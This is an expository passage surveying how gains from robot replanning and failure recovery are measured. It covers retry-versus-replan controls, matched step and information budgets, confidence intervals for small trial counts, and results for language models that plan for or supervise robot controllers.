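For a robot that succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts, pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do banking work, instead reports the chance that all k attempts succeed. For the same robot with k = 3, that chance is 4/120, or about 3%. Pass@k is a natural measure for programs because a user can run several and discard those that fail their tests, but a robot can't undo a failed attempt in which it broke a cup.

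**Practice before a test** lets a model learn from its failures before the test begins. Sharma and colleagues took a task that GPT-6 Astra had failed in all five trials and had the model write itself instructions based on those failures. It then succeeded in three of five new trials, and in five of five after revising the instructions using those results. Before the last five trials, it had therefore had ten graded practice runs, which is far more help than a robot gets when it must recover from its first mistake.

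The design of a test can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of robot. On the same 120 task instances in the LEAF tests, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 7% when only attempts without any error counted, 50% when attempts in which it repaired its own errors also counted, and 87% when it was allowed up to three attempts.

### What to hold equal

A robot that replans gets another attempt, more computing time and new information along with its new plan. To find out what replanning itself contributes, researchers have to give those extras to the robot that doesn't replan too.

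The model shows how much is at stake. Let q be the chance that a replanned attempt works after a failure, and q₀ the chance that a plain retry works. With no false alarms, one replanned attempt adds (1 − p)drq to the success rate. The part that replanning deserves credit for is only

(1 − p)dr(q − q₀)

With p = 0.4, d = 0.8 and r = 0.9 as before, and with q = 0.6 and q₀ = 0.4, the replanning robot gains 26 percentage points over a robot that stops after one attempt. A plain retry would have gained 17 of those points. Without a plain-retry control, all 26 would seem to come from better planning.

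Comparing against retries without feedback can even reverse the conclusion. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small language models on short programming tasks. The smallest Qwen model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first try. With up to eight retries, and able to see its failed program and the test results, it solved 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. But with the same number of retries and without seeing its earlier work, it solved 74.9%. The models that saw their failed programs often wrote nearly the same program again. For the largest of the three Qwen models, the two methods were statistically tied. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) had already reported that elaborate coding agents did no better than simple baselines such as retrying.

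These results come from small or older models writing code, and they don't carry over directly to the strongest models controlling robots. In the LEAF tests, GPT-6 Astra reached 86% within three attempts when it kept its history, compared with 62% when it didn't. That 24-point difference is better evidence of learning from failure than the 41-point rise from the first attempt to the third.

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for this kind of comparison. Every method starts from the same recorded first trial. If that trial fails, each method continues from the same restored state, with the same number of trials left and the same limit on actions per trial. The control is the same model with no memory of earlier trials. In tests of agents doing computer tasks under these rules, three existing ways of writing notes about failures each did better than the control in some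 settings and worse in others. One of them, Reflexion, raised success on a shopping task from 39% to 55% with one model and lowered it from 50% to 46% with another.

The size of the gain can also depend on the number of attempts. In *DecompGym* (2026), a test in which agents design optimisation algorithms, the first attempt failed in 119 cases. One retry with reflection on the failure solved 94 of them, while starting again from scratch solved 67. By the tenth attempt, the lead had shrunk from 27 cases to 7. The reflecting agents also received their previous program, so even the early lead can't be credited entirely to reflection.

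Besides attempts, a fair comparison of robots has to match steps, time, model calls and information, and few comparisons match all four. Naouali and colleagues compared a system that rewrites its control code every 50 steps with a version that wrote the code once. Both had the same simulator, tasks, language model and 500 steps. But the rewriting version typically called the model ten times, with new images each time, while the other called it once. The published prompt also tells the model that it only needs to handle the next phase of the task. If the single-call version received the same instruction, it may have written a program for only the first phase and had no chance to write the rest, which could explain some of the reported tenfold advantage. A third version that restarted its first program every 50 steps would have shown how much repetition contributes.

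Methods given the same number of steps can take very different amounts of time, because most simulators pause while the model computes. On RoboDojo, one of the simulated benchmarks in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the standard step budgets allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion, but the average episode took 55 minutes of computation. The same report also compared ways to combine GPT-6 Astra with a VLA. Having GPT-6 Astra review every movement used about 20 times as many tokens (the units of text and images that a model processes) as having it set subgoals for the VLA to carry out.

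Information is the hardest condition to equalise, because a closed loop depends on observing the results of actions. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) ran competing methods with the same robot, planner model, starting conditions and success test, and counted every model call. One competing method still made its whole plan from the first view, so it missed hidden objects, much like the robot in the Inner Monologue tests that looked only once. Testing an open-loop robot that receives the full scene in advance would help separate the benefit of seeing more from the benefit of recovering from failures.

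A simulator allows a stricter test, because researchers can replay the same failure with different repairs. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) did this for 386 blocked attempts at two-handed tool use, in which the hands had moved at the wrong time, pushed too weakly, or both. One method made a rough diagnosis and tried both repairs if the first one failed. It fixed 297 failures within two tries, the same number as a system that was given the true cause. On the first try, however, the system with the true cause fixed 289 and the rough method fixed 200. Knowing the cause saved second attempts, which matters if each attempt can break something.

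### What small numbers of trials can show

Robot trials are slow, so many published rates rest on ten or twenty of them. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% *Wilson intervals* for ten trials, which give a range of true success rates compatible with the count. For a measured rate p̂ in n trials, with z ≈ 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

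| Successes in 10 trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–28% |
| 3 | 11–60% |
| 6 | 31–83% |
| 8 | 49–94% |
| 10 | 72–100% |

One version of Kumar's cube-stacking controller added a retry after a failed grasp. It succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, compared with about 75% for the versions just before it. The confidence interval for 6 out of 10 includes 75%, so the retry may have helped, hurt or done nothing. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. By the same method, Kumar's four out of four for lifting the cube is compatible with a rate as low as 40%.

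Comparing two systems takes more trials than measuring one. *Physical AI* estimates that a test needs about 356 trials per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. Larger differences need fewer trials. In *CoTacWAM* (2026), a study of robots that use touch as well as vision, retries raised success at an insertion task from 50% to 80%, with 20 trials per condition. This result is encouraging but not conclusive. If the two conditions used separate sets of trials, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten even if retries had no effect (by Fisher's exact test).

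Small samples are more informative when both methods continue from the same recorded failures, as in VRL-Bench, because luck on the first attempt can't favour either method. Pooling tasks also helps. Naouali and colleagues ran one episode for each of 57 tasks, which is enough for a rough overall success rate but reveals little about any single task. For conclusions about individual tasks, *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task, which narrows the uncertainty near 50% success from about 30 percentage points either way to about 10.

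Percentages without trial counts hide how uncertain a comparison is. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of one robot policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). There is still an 11% chance that the second policy is better. The number of trials can also mislead if they all use the same few objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the relevant number for claims about unfamiliar objects is how many objects the researchers tested.

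Some methods need fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines tests that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough with scores for partial progress. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which 18 trials with graded scores were enough to establish a difference that would have taken 80 trials scored only as success or failure. For recovery, though, partial progress is only a supplement to the success rate, because a robot can regrasp the cup and earn a higher score without ever getting it into the cupboard.

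## How much does replanning raise success in controlled comparisons?

The most direct way to test replanning is to run the same robot on the same tasks with the recovery loop on and off. In the main comparisons of this kind, success rates rose by 4 to 70 percentage points, and in one case tenfold. Most of these comparisons switched off retries and new plans together, so a large gain doesn't necessarily mean the robot needed a new plan.

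### Retries and new plans, tested separately

Mukherjee, Paxton and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Reactive Long Horizon Task Execution via Visual Skill and Precondition Models*. Their robot arm, which used no language model, stacked four coloured blocks in a set order. A conventional planner chose the skills, and software trained in simulation used camera data to judge whether statements such as "the red block is in the gripper" were true.

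Before each skill, the robot checked the skill's preconditions. If they did not hold, it stepped back through its plan, much as PLANEX did, until it reached a skill it could perform, and carried on from there. The researchers called this a retry, although it could repeat several steps. If no step was possible, or the robot had already tried a skill too many times, the full system made a new plan from the current scene. The table gives the number of successful episodes.

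| Task | Episodes per version | No recovery | Retries only | Retries and new plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, real robot | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Stacking, simulation | 250 | 229 | 239 | 245 |
| Reordering, simulation, scene reset every time | 250 | 210 | 223 | 240 |
| Reordering, simulation, scene reset only after a failure | 250 | 208 | 212 | 232 |

On the real robot, retries account for five of the seven extra towers and new plans for the other two. With ten trials per version, the difference between six and eight towers could easily be due to chance. New plans would plausibly help, though, because a half-built tower sometimes toppled and a block landed outside the arm's working area. The old plan had no step that could bring the block back, but a new plan could start by pulling it closer.

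The simulated reordering task is better evidence because it has many more trials. The robot had to rebuild a tower of blocks in a different order, which took up to 12 actions. When the simulator reset the scene after every episode, 13 episodes succeeded only after a retry and 17 more only after a new plan. When it reset the scene only after failures, 4 episodes succeeded only after a retry and 20 only after a new plan.

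*AEROS* (2026) describes a similar three-way test, in which one alignment step failed at random half the time. Over 100 trials per version, success was 49% with no recovery and 79% with one retry, close to the 75% expected from two attempts that each succeed half the time. Adding an action that reset the alignment, followed by a new plan, raised success to 100%. The retry therefore accounted for 30 of the 51 percentage points gained. This split is approximate, because the robot could also replan after earlier steps in the retry version.

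Retrying can help a lot even without a planner. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) added a rule to existing VLAs. When a monitor predicts failure, the arm retreats towards an earlier position and the unchanged model tries again. The new try may go differently because the arm doesn't return to exactly the same place, or because the scene has changed. On LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks, this cut failure rates by 19–48% in relative terms. For a model that fails 39% of the time, as one of them did, cuts of that size would raise success by 7 to 19 percentage points.

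Some researchers use "retry" for something closer to replanning. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), a retry could mean choosing a different grasp after the motion software had rejected one. Switching off retries lowered average success by 47.5 points, compared with 25 points for removing the task graph that ordered the robot's actions.

### Actions that fail at random

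*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as planners for simulated household chores. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote the action sequences and the researchers made actions fail with a fixed probability. The model could replan up to three times.

| Chance that an action fails | Plan runs to the end, no replanning | Plan runs to the end, replanning | Goal reached, no replanning | Goal reached, replanning |
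|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 85% | 50% | 65% |
| 10% | 25% | 70% | 15% | 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 65% | 5% | 45% |

Without replanning, success falls steeply because a single failed action can ruin the whole run. At these three failure rates, a faultless plan of ten actions would finish 60%, 35% and 11% of the time, which is not far from what Li and colleagues measured.

Replanning raised goal success by 40 percentage points at failure rates of both 10% and 20%. Success with replanning was 3.7 times success without it at the 10% rate, and 9 times at the 20% rate. The second ratio is larger because robots without replanning succeeded less often at that rate, not because replanning helped more.

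When a failure is random, repeating the same action will probably work. The experiment had no condition that only retried, so it doesn't show how much the new plans contributed. It was probably also small, since every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 tasks per condition. With that few tasks, one task could change a rate by 5 percentage points.

A separate experiment, with no random failures, tested whether GPT-4o could repair its own faulty plans. After each failed attempt, the model received an error message with either the type of mistake, such as a missing step, or a list of the goals it had not met. Three chances to replan raised goal success from 65.2% to 77.4%. The share of plans with a missing step fell from 25.3% to 14.1%, but the share with an unnecessary action rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes added unnecessary actions when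 building on its previous attempts. This increase was much smaller than the improvement, but it could matter more on a physical robot, where each extra action takes time and the robot might drop something.

### Changed rooms and dropped blocks

*LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025) splits replanning into three calls to a vision-language model, called look, explain and replan. In the first call, the model receives a camera image and the name of the failed action, describes the scene and suggests why the action failed. In the second, it explains how to correct the plan, and in the third, it writes the corrected plan in the format the robot needs.

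To isolate replanning, the researchers gave the simulated robots a correct starting plan and, in the main tests, reliable notice of each failure. Two of their datasets use the household simulators ALFRED and VirtualHome, with roughly 500 episodes each. In half of these episodes, an object was not in the state the plan assumed. For example, the plan might say "open the microwave" when the microwave was already open. The third dataset has 100 tabletop episodes in which the robot might drop a block whenever it picked one up or placed it. In the table, the text-only version was told that an action had failed but received no image. The one-call version received the image and wrote a new plan straight away.

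| Dataset (model) | No replanning | Text only | One call with image | LERa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED, seen rooms (GPT-4o) | 33.0% | 34.4% | 33.0% | 49.6% |
| ALFRED, unseen rooms (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 34.2% | 32.0% | 53.6% |
| VirtualHome (GPT-4o) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 94.1% |
| Tabletop (GPT-4o) | 19.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Tabletop (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 19.0% | 56.0% | 82.0% | 86.0% |

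LERa's gains range from 17 points in the seen ALFRED rooms to 67 points on the tabletop with Gemini. The VirtualHome baseline was 50% because half the episodes contained a change, and the robot completed all the unchanged episodes and none of the changed ones. To gain 44 points there, LERa must have solved about 88% of the changed episodes. If only one episode in ten had contained a change, solving the same share of them would have produced a gain of about 9 points.

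The middle columns show that the gain depends heavily on the type of fault. A dropped block needs little diagnosis, so even the text-only version gained 34 points or more on the tabletop. It gained nothing in VirtualHome, where a model that has no information that the microwave is open has little basis for changing the plan. More surprisingly, adding the image alone hardly helped there either. Success rose only when the model first had to describe the scene and name a likely cause. With that step but not the explanation step, success was already 93%.

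The explanation step had mixed effects. Without it, success in the ALFRED rooms was about 34%, almost the same as with no replanning. On the tabletop with GPT-4o, though, success was 79% without it and 67% with it. Some of the remaining tabletop failures came from blocks that had fallen where the gripper couldn't pick them up. In others, the model fixed the drop but also moved blocks that were already in the right place.

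Pchelintsev and colleagues then tried LERa on a real arm that moved objects from a table to a container. LERa replanned successfully in 15 of 18 series. In one series, the vision software had labelled a green pear as an apple, and the arm couldn't lift it. LERa first had the robot try again. After the pear had turned slightly, the model identified it as something other than an apple and dropped that step from the plan. The result is promising, but with only 18 series, the true success rate could plausibly be between 61% and 94%, and the experiment had no comparison without replanning. Some of the failed actions were inaccurate grasps, which a plain retry might also have fixed.

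### Rewriting the control code

The tenfold rise comes from the code-rewriting system that Naouali and colleagues built. It completed 35.1% of 57 simulated tasks, compared with 3.5% when the model wrote the code once. In tasks completed:

| Scenes | Tasks | Code written once | Code rewritten every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up single objects | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Kitchens | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| Living rooms | 17 | 0 | 4 |
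| **All** | **57** | **2** | **20** |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the ratio is imprecise because the single-program version completed only two tasks. Had it completed four, the gain would have been fivefold. The paper reports that the confidence intervals do not overlap in any group of scenes. That holds for the kitchens, but Wilson intervals overlap for single objects (2–40% and 31–83%) and for living rooms (0–18% and 10–47%).

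To see where the gain came from, the researchers examined 75 pick-and-place episodes, including some from outside the main test. In 55 of them, the gripper closed near the object at least once without picking it up. The robot later lifted the object in 15 of those 55 episodes (27.3%), typically three rewrites after a miss. These count as recoveries even if the robot then missed the basket.

Naouali and colleagues set the recovery rate of the single-program version to zero by definition instead of measuring it, although that program could in principle have contained a rule for opening the gripper and trying again. Without the plain-retry control mentioned in the previous section, it is unclear how much of the 32-point gain required new code.

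Recovery rates also depend on what researchers count. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which tested newer models controlling robots directly, found that the models had recovered from 57.7% of failed actions by the end of the episode. That figure is a share of failed actions, while the 27.3% is a share of episodes. Both include recoveries in episodes that later failed.

### Two humanoid robots

The smallest gains come from a robot whose recovery was mostly a retry planned in advance. In *Autonomous Behavior Planning For Humanoid Loco-manipulation Through Grounded Language Model*, Wang, Laurenzi and Tsagarakis (2024) used CENTAURO, a robot with a humanoid upper body on four wheeled legs. GPT-4 wrote the full sequence of actions before the robot moved, including checks and what to do if a check failed. The robot grasped again unless the gripper's force reading and a VLM's check of the camera image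 both confirmed the grasp. The researchers say the system lacks real-time replanning.

| Task | Setting | No recovery | Recovery | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Simulation | 84% | 88% | 11 s |
| Pick up an object | Real robot | 80% | 88% | 46 s |
| Pick and place | Simulation | 76% | 84% | 57 s |
| Pick and place | Real robot | 72% | 80% | 43 s |

Each rate comes from 25 trials, so a gain of 8 points means two more successful trials. The four rows together show 78 successes in 100 trials without recovery and 85 with it, a difference that could still be due to chance. Asking for recovery also made planning slightly harder. GPT-4 got 42 of 50 pick-and-place plans right without recovery steps and 40 with them.

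Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ActOR*, report much larger gains with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, planning for a humanoid that clears up operating rooms after surgery. The planner works from a shared list of objects and positions, which the system updates from a wall camera and one on the robot's head. After a failure, the planner can retry, change its approach or skip the object. In the open-loop version, the episode ends as soon as a skill reports a failure.

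In 60 simulated trials per version, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 46.7% in open loop and 83.3% in closed loop, a gain of 37 points. When they planted a fault in every trial, such as stopping the robot one to two metres short of its target, success was 8.3% in open loop and 51.7% in closed loop, a gain of 43 points. They note that the open-loop version removes both retries and replanning, so the comparison does not separate their effects. They also tested the closed-loop system on a real humanoid, which put a bottle in the correct bin in 14 of 20 trials, but they ran no open-loop comparison there.

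### Feedback without a failed action

Some results that look like recovery involve no execution failure. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (Siburian, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) describes ViLaIn-TAMP, a planner for two robot arms that prepare food. Its language models translate an instruction and an image into a formal list of objects, starting conditions and goals. Conventional software then searches for a sequence of actions and checks whether the arms can carry it out without colliding. If they can't, a model receives a report of the problem and revises the list, up to three times. In one example, one arm can't fetch the knife because the other arm, holding a cucumber in place, blocks it.

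This *corrective planning* raised mean success on five simulated tasks by 32.9 points, from a baseline of 45%. All the corrections happen before the arms move, so they can fix bad plans but not failed actions. They also help less when the first plan is better. When Siburian and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, success without corrections rose to 55% and the gain from corrections shrank to about 28 points.

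In tests on real arms, these corrections could not fix some problems. Slicing often pushed the food into a position from which the robot could not recover with its next grasp, and the cut pieces were soft and slippery.

Feedback can also help when nothing has gone wrong. In a real-robot test in *Look Before You Leap* (2023), the robot had to hold a can of cola until a person took it. It succeeded 20% of the time without camera feedback and 80% with it, because the feedback improved its timing rather than helping it recover from a failure.

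### Why the gains differ so much

The table below compares tests in which actions failed or the scene didn't match the plan. The last column gives the share of failures that the recovery loop removed, which is the gain in success rate divided by the failure rate without the loop. In the probability model from the previous section, this share is the product *drq*, the probability that the robot notices the failure, can still finish the task, and succeeds on the next attempt.

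| Test | Without loop | With loop | Gain (points) | Ratio | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, simulation (Mukherjee) | 91.6% | 98.0% | 6 | 1.1 | 76% |
| Stacking, real robot (Mukherjee) | 10% | 80% | 70 | 8.0 | 78% |
| CENTAURO, all four rows (Wang) | 78% | 85% | 7 | 1.1 | 32% |
| Rewriting control code (Naouali) | 3.5% | 35.1% | 32 | 10.0 | 33% |
| 5% random failures (Li) | 50% | 65% | 15 | 1.3 | 30% |
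| 20% random failures (Li) | 5% | 45% | 40 | 9.0 | 42% |
| ALFRED, unseen rooms (Pchelintsev) | 31.7% | 53.6% | 22 | 1.7 | 32% |
| VirtualHome (Pchelintsev) | 50.0% | 94.1% | 44 | 1.9 | 88% |
| Operating rooms, no planted faults (Zhang) | 46.7% | 83.3% | 37 | 1.8 | 69% |
| Operating rooms, planted faults (Zhang) | 8.3% | 51.7% | 43 | 6.2 | 47% |

**Baseline success rates**, meaning those without replanning, explain much of the range. Mukherjee and colleagues used the same kind of recovery loop for the same stacking task in simulation and on the real robot. The gain was 6 points in one setting and 70 in the other, but the loop removed about three quarters of the failures in both. The CENTAURO and code-rewriting results are at opposite ends of the range of ratios, yet each loop removed about a third of the failures. The two systems aren't necessarily equally good, because their tasks and faults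 were very different. But the "tenfold" and "7 points" figures depend more on how often the robots failed without the loop than on how well they recovered with it.

The type of fault also matters, because slips and traps require different responses. On tasks with a single trap, Xie and colleagues found that in 20% of paired runs the model succeeded only when it kept its history between attempts, and in 1% it succeeded only when it didn't.

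In the operating rooms, closing the loop raised completed trials from 2 to 15 out of 24 when the robot had stopped short of its target, and from 3 to 11 out of 18 when the researchers had moved the object. It helped less when they had shifted the gripper by 5 to 8 cm, raising completed trials from 0 to 5 out of 18, even though the shift affected only the first grasp. This is perhaps because the bad grasp pushed the object into a more awkward position.

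Perfect information makes recovery easier. Li and colleagues' simulator gave the model feedback on what kind of mistake its plans contained. Naouali and colleagues had their simulator supply exact object positions so they could test code rewriting separately from errors in vision. A robot that had to locate the objects itself would probably do worse.

Pchelintsev and colleagues measured part of this effect by making the failure checker unreliable. In unseen ALFRED rooms, LERa raised success by 15 points when the checker was wrong about 2.5% of the time, but by only 8 points when it was wrong 15% of the time. On Zhang and colleagues' real humanoid, five of the six failed trials began with the VLM missing or misidentifying the bottle. Better replanning can't do much about these failures, because the bottle isn't on the planner's list.

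**Task length** can raise or lower the gain from replanning. A long task gives an open-loop robot more chances to fail. In the operating-room task with two objects and a planted fault, the open-loop robot completed none of its 20 trials, while the closed-loop robot completed 12. But a longer task also leaves more to do after a recovery. Rewriting the code removed 5 of 9 failures when the robot had to pick up single objects, 9 of 29 in the kitchens and 4 of 17 in the living rooms, where tasks tended to have more stages. Each of these episodes was limited to 500 steps, so a robot that needed several rewrites to recover from a missed grasp had fewer steps left for the rest of the task.

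**The rules for the open-loop robot** also affect the comparison. In the operating-room tests, it had to stop at the first failure it noticed. In the LERa tests, it went on to the next action, and in Naouali and colleagues' tests, it kept running the same program. A robot that must stop loses every episode in which it notices a failure, including those that one more grasp would have saved. Letting the robot continue would therefore have produced some of the 37-point gain in operating rooms without planted faults, even without replanning. Testing a retries-only version, like the one in the block-stacking tests, would show how much.

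## How far do more attempts carry the strongest models?

In most of the tests so far, the robot had a fixed number of steps and could run out while still making progress. An October 2026 report, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, examined how much this limit matters by giving GPT-6 Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps. The model's success rate rose from 28% to 82% on one set of simulated tasks, but reached only 29% on another.

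### Ten times the steps

The researchers tested the model on 12 simulated benchmarks covering robot arms, humanoids, many-fingered hands and navigation. Before most of the tests, the model studied recorded demonstrations and wrote itself a *knowledge package* of task notes, example motions and images, small helper programs, and checks with suggested remedies for failures. The researchers then froze the package. The model learned from the demonstrations through *in-context learning*, which means its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, did not change.

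Each test episode began in a fresh session with the frozen package. In the manipulation tests, an episode that hit the standard limit continued from the same state until it had used ten times that limit. The model kept its record of earlier attempts and nobody reset the scene, so the additional attempts were retries within the same episode.

The second column below shows how many episodes succeeded within the standard step limit. The last column shows what share of the rest succeeded with extra steps.

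| Benchmark | Standard steps | Up to 10 times | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (two arms at a table) | 27.6% | 81.9% | 75% |
| Bench2Dex (two many-fingered hands) | 25.6% | 61.5% | 48% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long (long chains of skills) | 82.2% | 98.9% | 94% |
| DexJoCo (many-fingered hands) | 78.2% | 87.3% | 42% |
| RoboLab (no demonstrations available) | 57.1% | 69.2% | 28% |
| VLN-CE R2R (following a route) | 85.0% | 88.0% | 20% |
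| LHPR-VLN (several destinations in order) | 25.4% | 28.9% | 5% |

With extra steps, the system's success rate on RoboDojo rose from 27.6% (58 of 210 episodes) to 81.9% (172 episodes). The starting figure comes from the report's appendix. The main chart shows a higher one, 54.2%, but that run also had help from a VLA. On Bench2Dex, successes rose from 20 out of 78 to 48, though six of the 26 tasks stayed at zero. The team also reports 37.0% on BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household chores, but did not extend its already long budget, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of extra steps.

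Some of the added successes involved replanning. In one DexJoCo episode, a model folding a pair of glasses switched to approaching them from the side, tested its grip with a small lift, and finished after the standard limit had passed. The team writes that successful recoveries usually involved a change of strategy. But the team didn't test a version that could only repeat its actions, so the 54-point gain on RoboDojo combines the effects of new plans, plain retries, and extra time for slow work.

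### How soon the extra steps paid off

The team counted successes at each multiple of the standard limit, from one to ten. An episode completed within one limit also counts at every higher limit, so the count can only rise or level off. Token use roughly indicates how early the gains came, which varies greatly by task.

On RoboDojo's memory tasks, successes rose from 21 to 29 out of 30 while average token use rose by 4%, so the episodes cut off by the standard limit must have been almost finished. LIBERO-Ultra-Long looks similar, since the average episode had completed 95.7% of its chain by the standard limit. Fastening screws took much longer, with token use rising eightfold as successes rose from zero to three out of five episodes.

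Across all RoboDojo tasks, token use roughly tripled although the step limit rose tenfold, so many episodes ended well before the new limit.

Extra steps also give the robot more chances to undo its own work. In one RoboDojo task, the model put away a laptop and hung headphones on a stand, but then went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off. It never completed this task in five episodes, although its average score for partial progress rose from 8 to 40 out of 100. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes another way to get stuck, in which GPT-6 Astra opened a drawer as planned and the drawer then blocked its way to the bowl it needed next.

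### Why navigation gained so little

In LHPR-VLN, a simulated robot has to reach two to four places in a set order. It announces each arrival, and the simulator moves on to the next destination whether or not the robot was in the right place. A single wrong announcement therefore makes the episode a failure, however many steps remain.

With the larger budget, the model reached about 63% of individual destinations. If success at each destination were independent of the others, a robot with three destinations would reach them all about 25% of the time, close to the 28.9% the team measured for whole episodes.

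Even that small gain seems to come more from a second run than from extra steps. The model first completed 24 of 114 episodes under the standard limit. The team then reran the 90 failures with the larger budget and kept the better result for each, which raised the total to 29 within the standard limit and 33 within ten times that limit. Five of the nine added successes therefore needed no extra steps. They may reflect luck, or the model may have behaved differently because the team told it how large its budget was. The pattern is the same on the R2R route-following test, where rerunning the failures raised success from 80% to 85% within the standard limit and 88% within ten times that limit.

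### Separating demonstrations from steps

RoboDojo gives a rough idea of how much each kind of help contributed. In the team's own test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 15.6% of episodes with standard steps and no knowledge package. Adding the package raised this to 29.7%, and also allowing extra steps raised it to 83.3%. This suggests that the package's demonstrations added about 14 percentage points and the extra steps about 54. These rates weight RoboDojo's five task groups equally, whereas the 27.6% and 81.9% above weight all 42 tasks equally.

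The split is only approximate, because the package included advice on recovering from failures and no RoboDojo run allowed extra steps without the package. The task groups provide some further evidence. The first column of figures comes from an earlier published run of the same model, with different control software and ten times as many episodes.

| RoboDojo task group | Published run, no demonstrations | Package, standard steps | Package, up to 10 times |
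|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 32.7% | 28.3% | 75.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 15.0% | 87.5% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 70.0% | 96.7% |
| Open | 31.0% | 15.0% | 67.5% |

The Open group had no demonstrations of its own tasks, and its package came from demonstrations of the other four groups. With the standard number of steps, the model did worse on this group than in the published run. The borrowed package may have been useless or even harmful, but the different software could also explain the gap. Extra steps raised successes from 6 to 27 out of 40, which is good evidence that more steps can help a lot without demonstrations of the task.

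In contrast, demonstrations helped more than extra steps on SIMPLE, a set of humanoid tasks. Across 120 episodes of four tasks, demonstrations raised success from 70.8% to 90.8% at the standard step budget. In a separate comparison of budgets on 80 episodes, the model with demonstrations completed 77 at the standard budget, which left only three failures for extra steps to fix. It completed 79 with a larger budget.

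A newer study, *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit from demonstrations. It tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo with and without one demonstration per task, and with a limit of 500 control steps. The model scored 38.0 out of 100 without a demonstration, counting partial progress. It scored 39.9 with 16 images from a successful episode and 35.2 with a written record of the same episode. The researchers ran each version once, on 111 episodes, and did not consider either difference a clear effect.

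In one of their tasks, demonstrations improved the model's approach but not its score. The robot has to flip a game tile and add it to a row, which one arm cannot do alone. Without a demonstration, the model never tried to pass the tile to the other arm. With either form of demonstration, it copied the handover but then knocked over the row with its final push and scored zero. In the October report, GPT-6 Astra had ten demonstrations of this task and completed it in all five episodes within the larger budget, using only 9% more tokens than it had used by the standard limit. The fuller demonstrations probably mattered more than the extra steps.

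Demonstrations and extra steps may also reinforce each other. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) gave agents zero to six more steps than the shortest possible solution required. With no extra steps, agents without prior experience never succeeded, while those with examples in their prompt succeeded 15% of the time. Success rates rose with every increase in the step budget, and rose faster for agents with prior experience.

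More interaction can still help when the model has no examples to follow. In *OpenRUA* (2026), doubling the number of turns from 100 to 200 raised Claude Opus 5's success rate on a set of long simulated tasks from 50% to 70%. Longer reasoning helps less reliably. *OpenRUA* also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 69.0% at high reasoning effort and 62.5% at medium, but Wang and colleagues found no gain from the same change on RoboDojo.

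### Supervising a trained robot model

A general model can also leave the movements to a VLA and step in when it predicts that a movement will go wrong. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested this on RoboDojo within the standard step limit, using a VLA trained on the benchmark's demonstrations.

| How the robot was controlled | Success |
|---|---|
| VLA alone | 6.91% |
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals, VLA carries them out (open loop) | 5.83% |
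| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.56% |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews every action the VLA proposes | 23.61% |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews four proposed actions at a time | 25.83% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, with knowledge package | 29.67% |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews two at a time, with knowledge package | 54.17% |

Setting subgoals did not help, presumably because the VLA still made the same bad movements and nothing stopped them. Reviewing the movements first added about 10 points to GPT-6 Astra's result alone, and about 25 points when the model also had its package. A similar system that the team entered on the benchmark's public leaderboard succeeded in 49.17% of episodes.

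*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) had reported a less favourable result three months earlier. In the study, language models controlled simulated and real robots, from a simple pendulum to a humanoid. In one test, the models supervised a VLA called MolmoAct on 40 kitchen-style tasks and could accept, edit or replace each movement it proposed. Without MolmoAct, the best model succeeded only 5.5% of the time. Every model did much better with it, but every supervised system did worse than MolmoAct on its own.

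The strongest model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, lost more than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good movements too often. The ranking changed on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, where several models had some success but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. These results are less certain than those for the familiar tasks because they rest on 36 trials per model rather than 200.

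The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Let v be the chance that the VLA would succeed alone, h the chance that a supervisor rescues an episode the VLA would have failed, and c the chance that it spoils one the VLA would have completed. Supervised success is then

v(1 − c) + (1 − v)h

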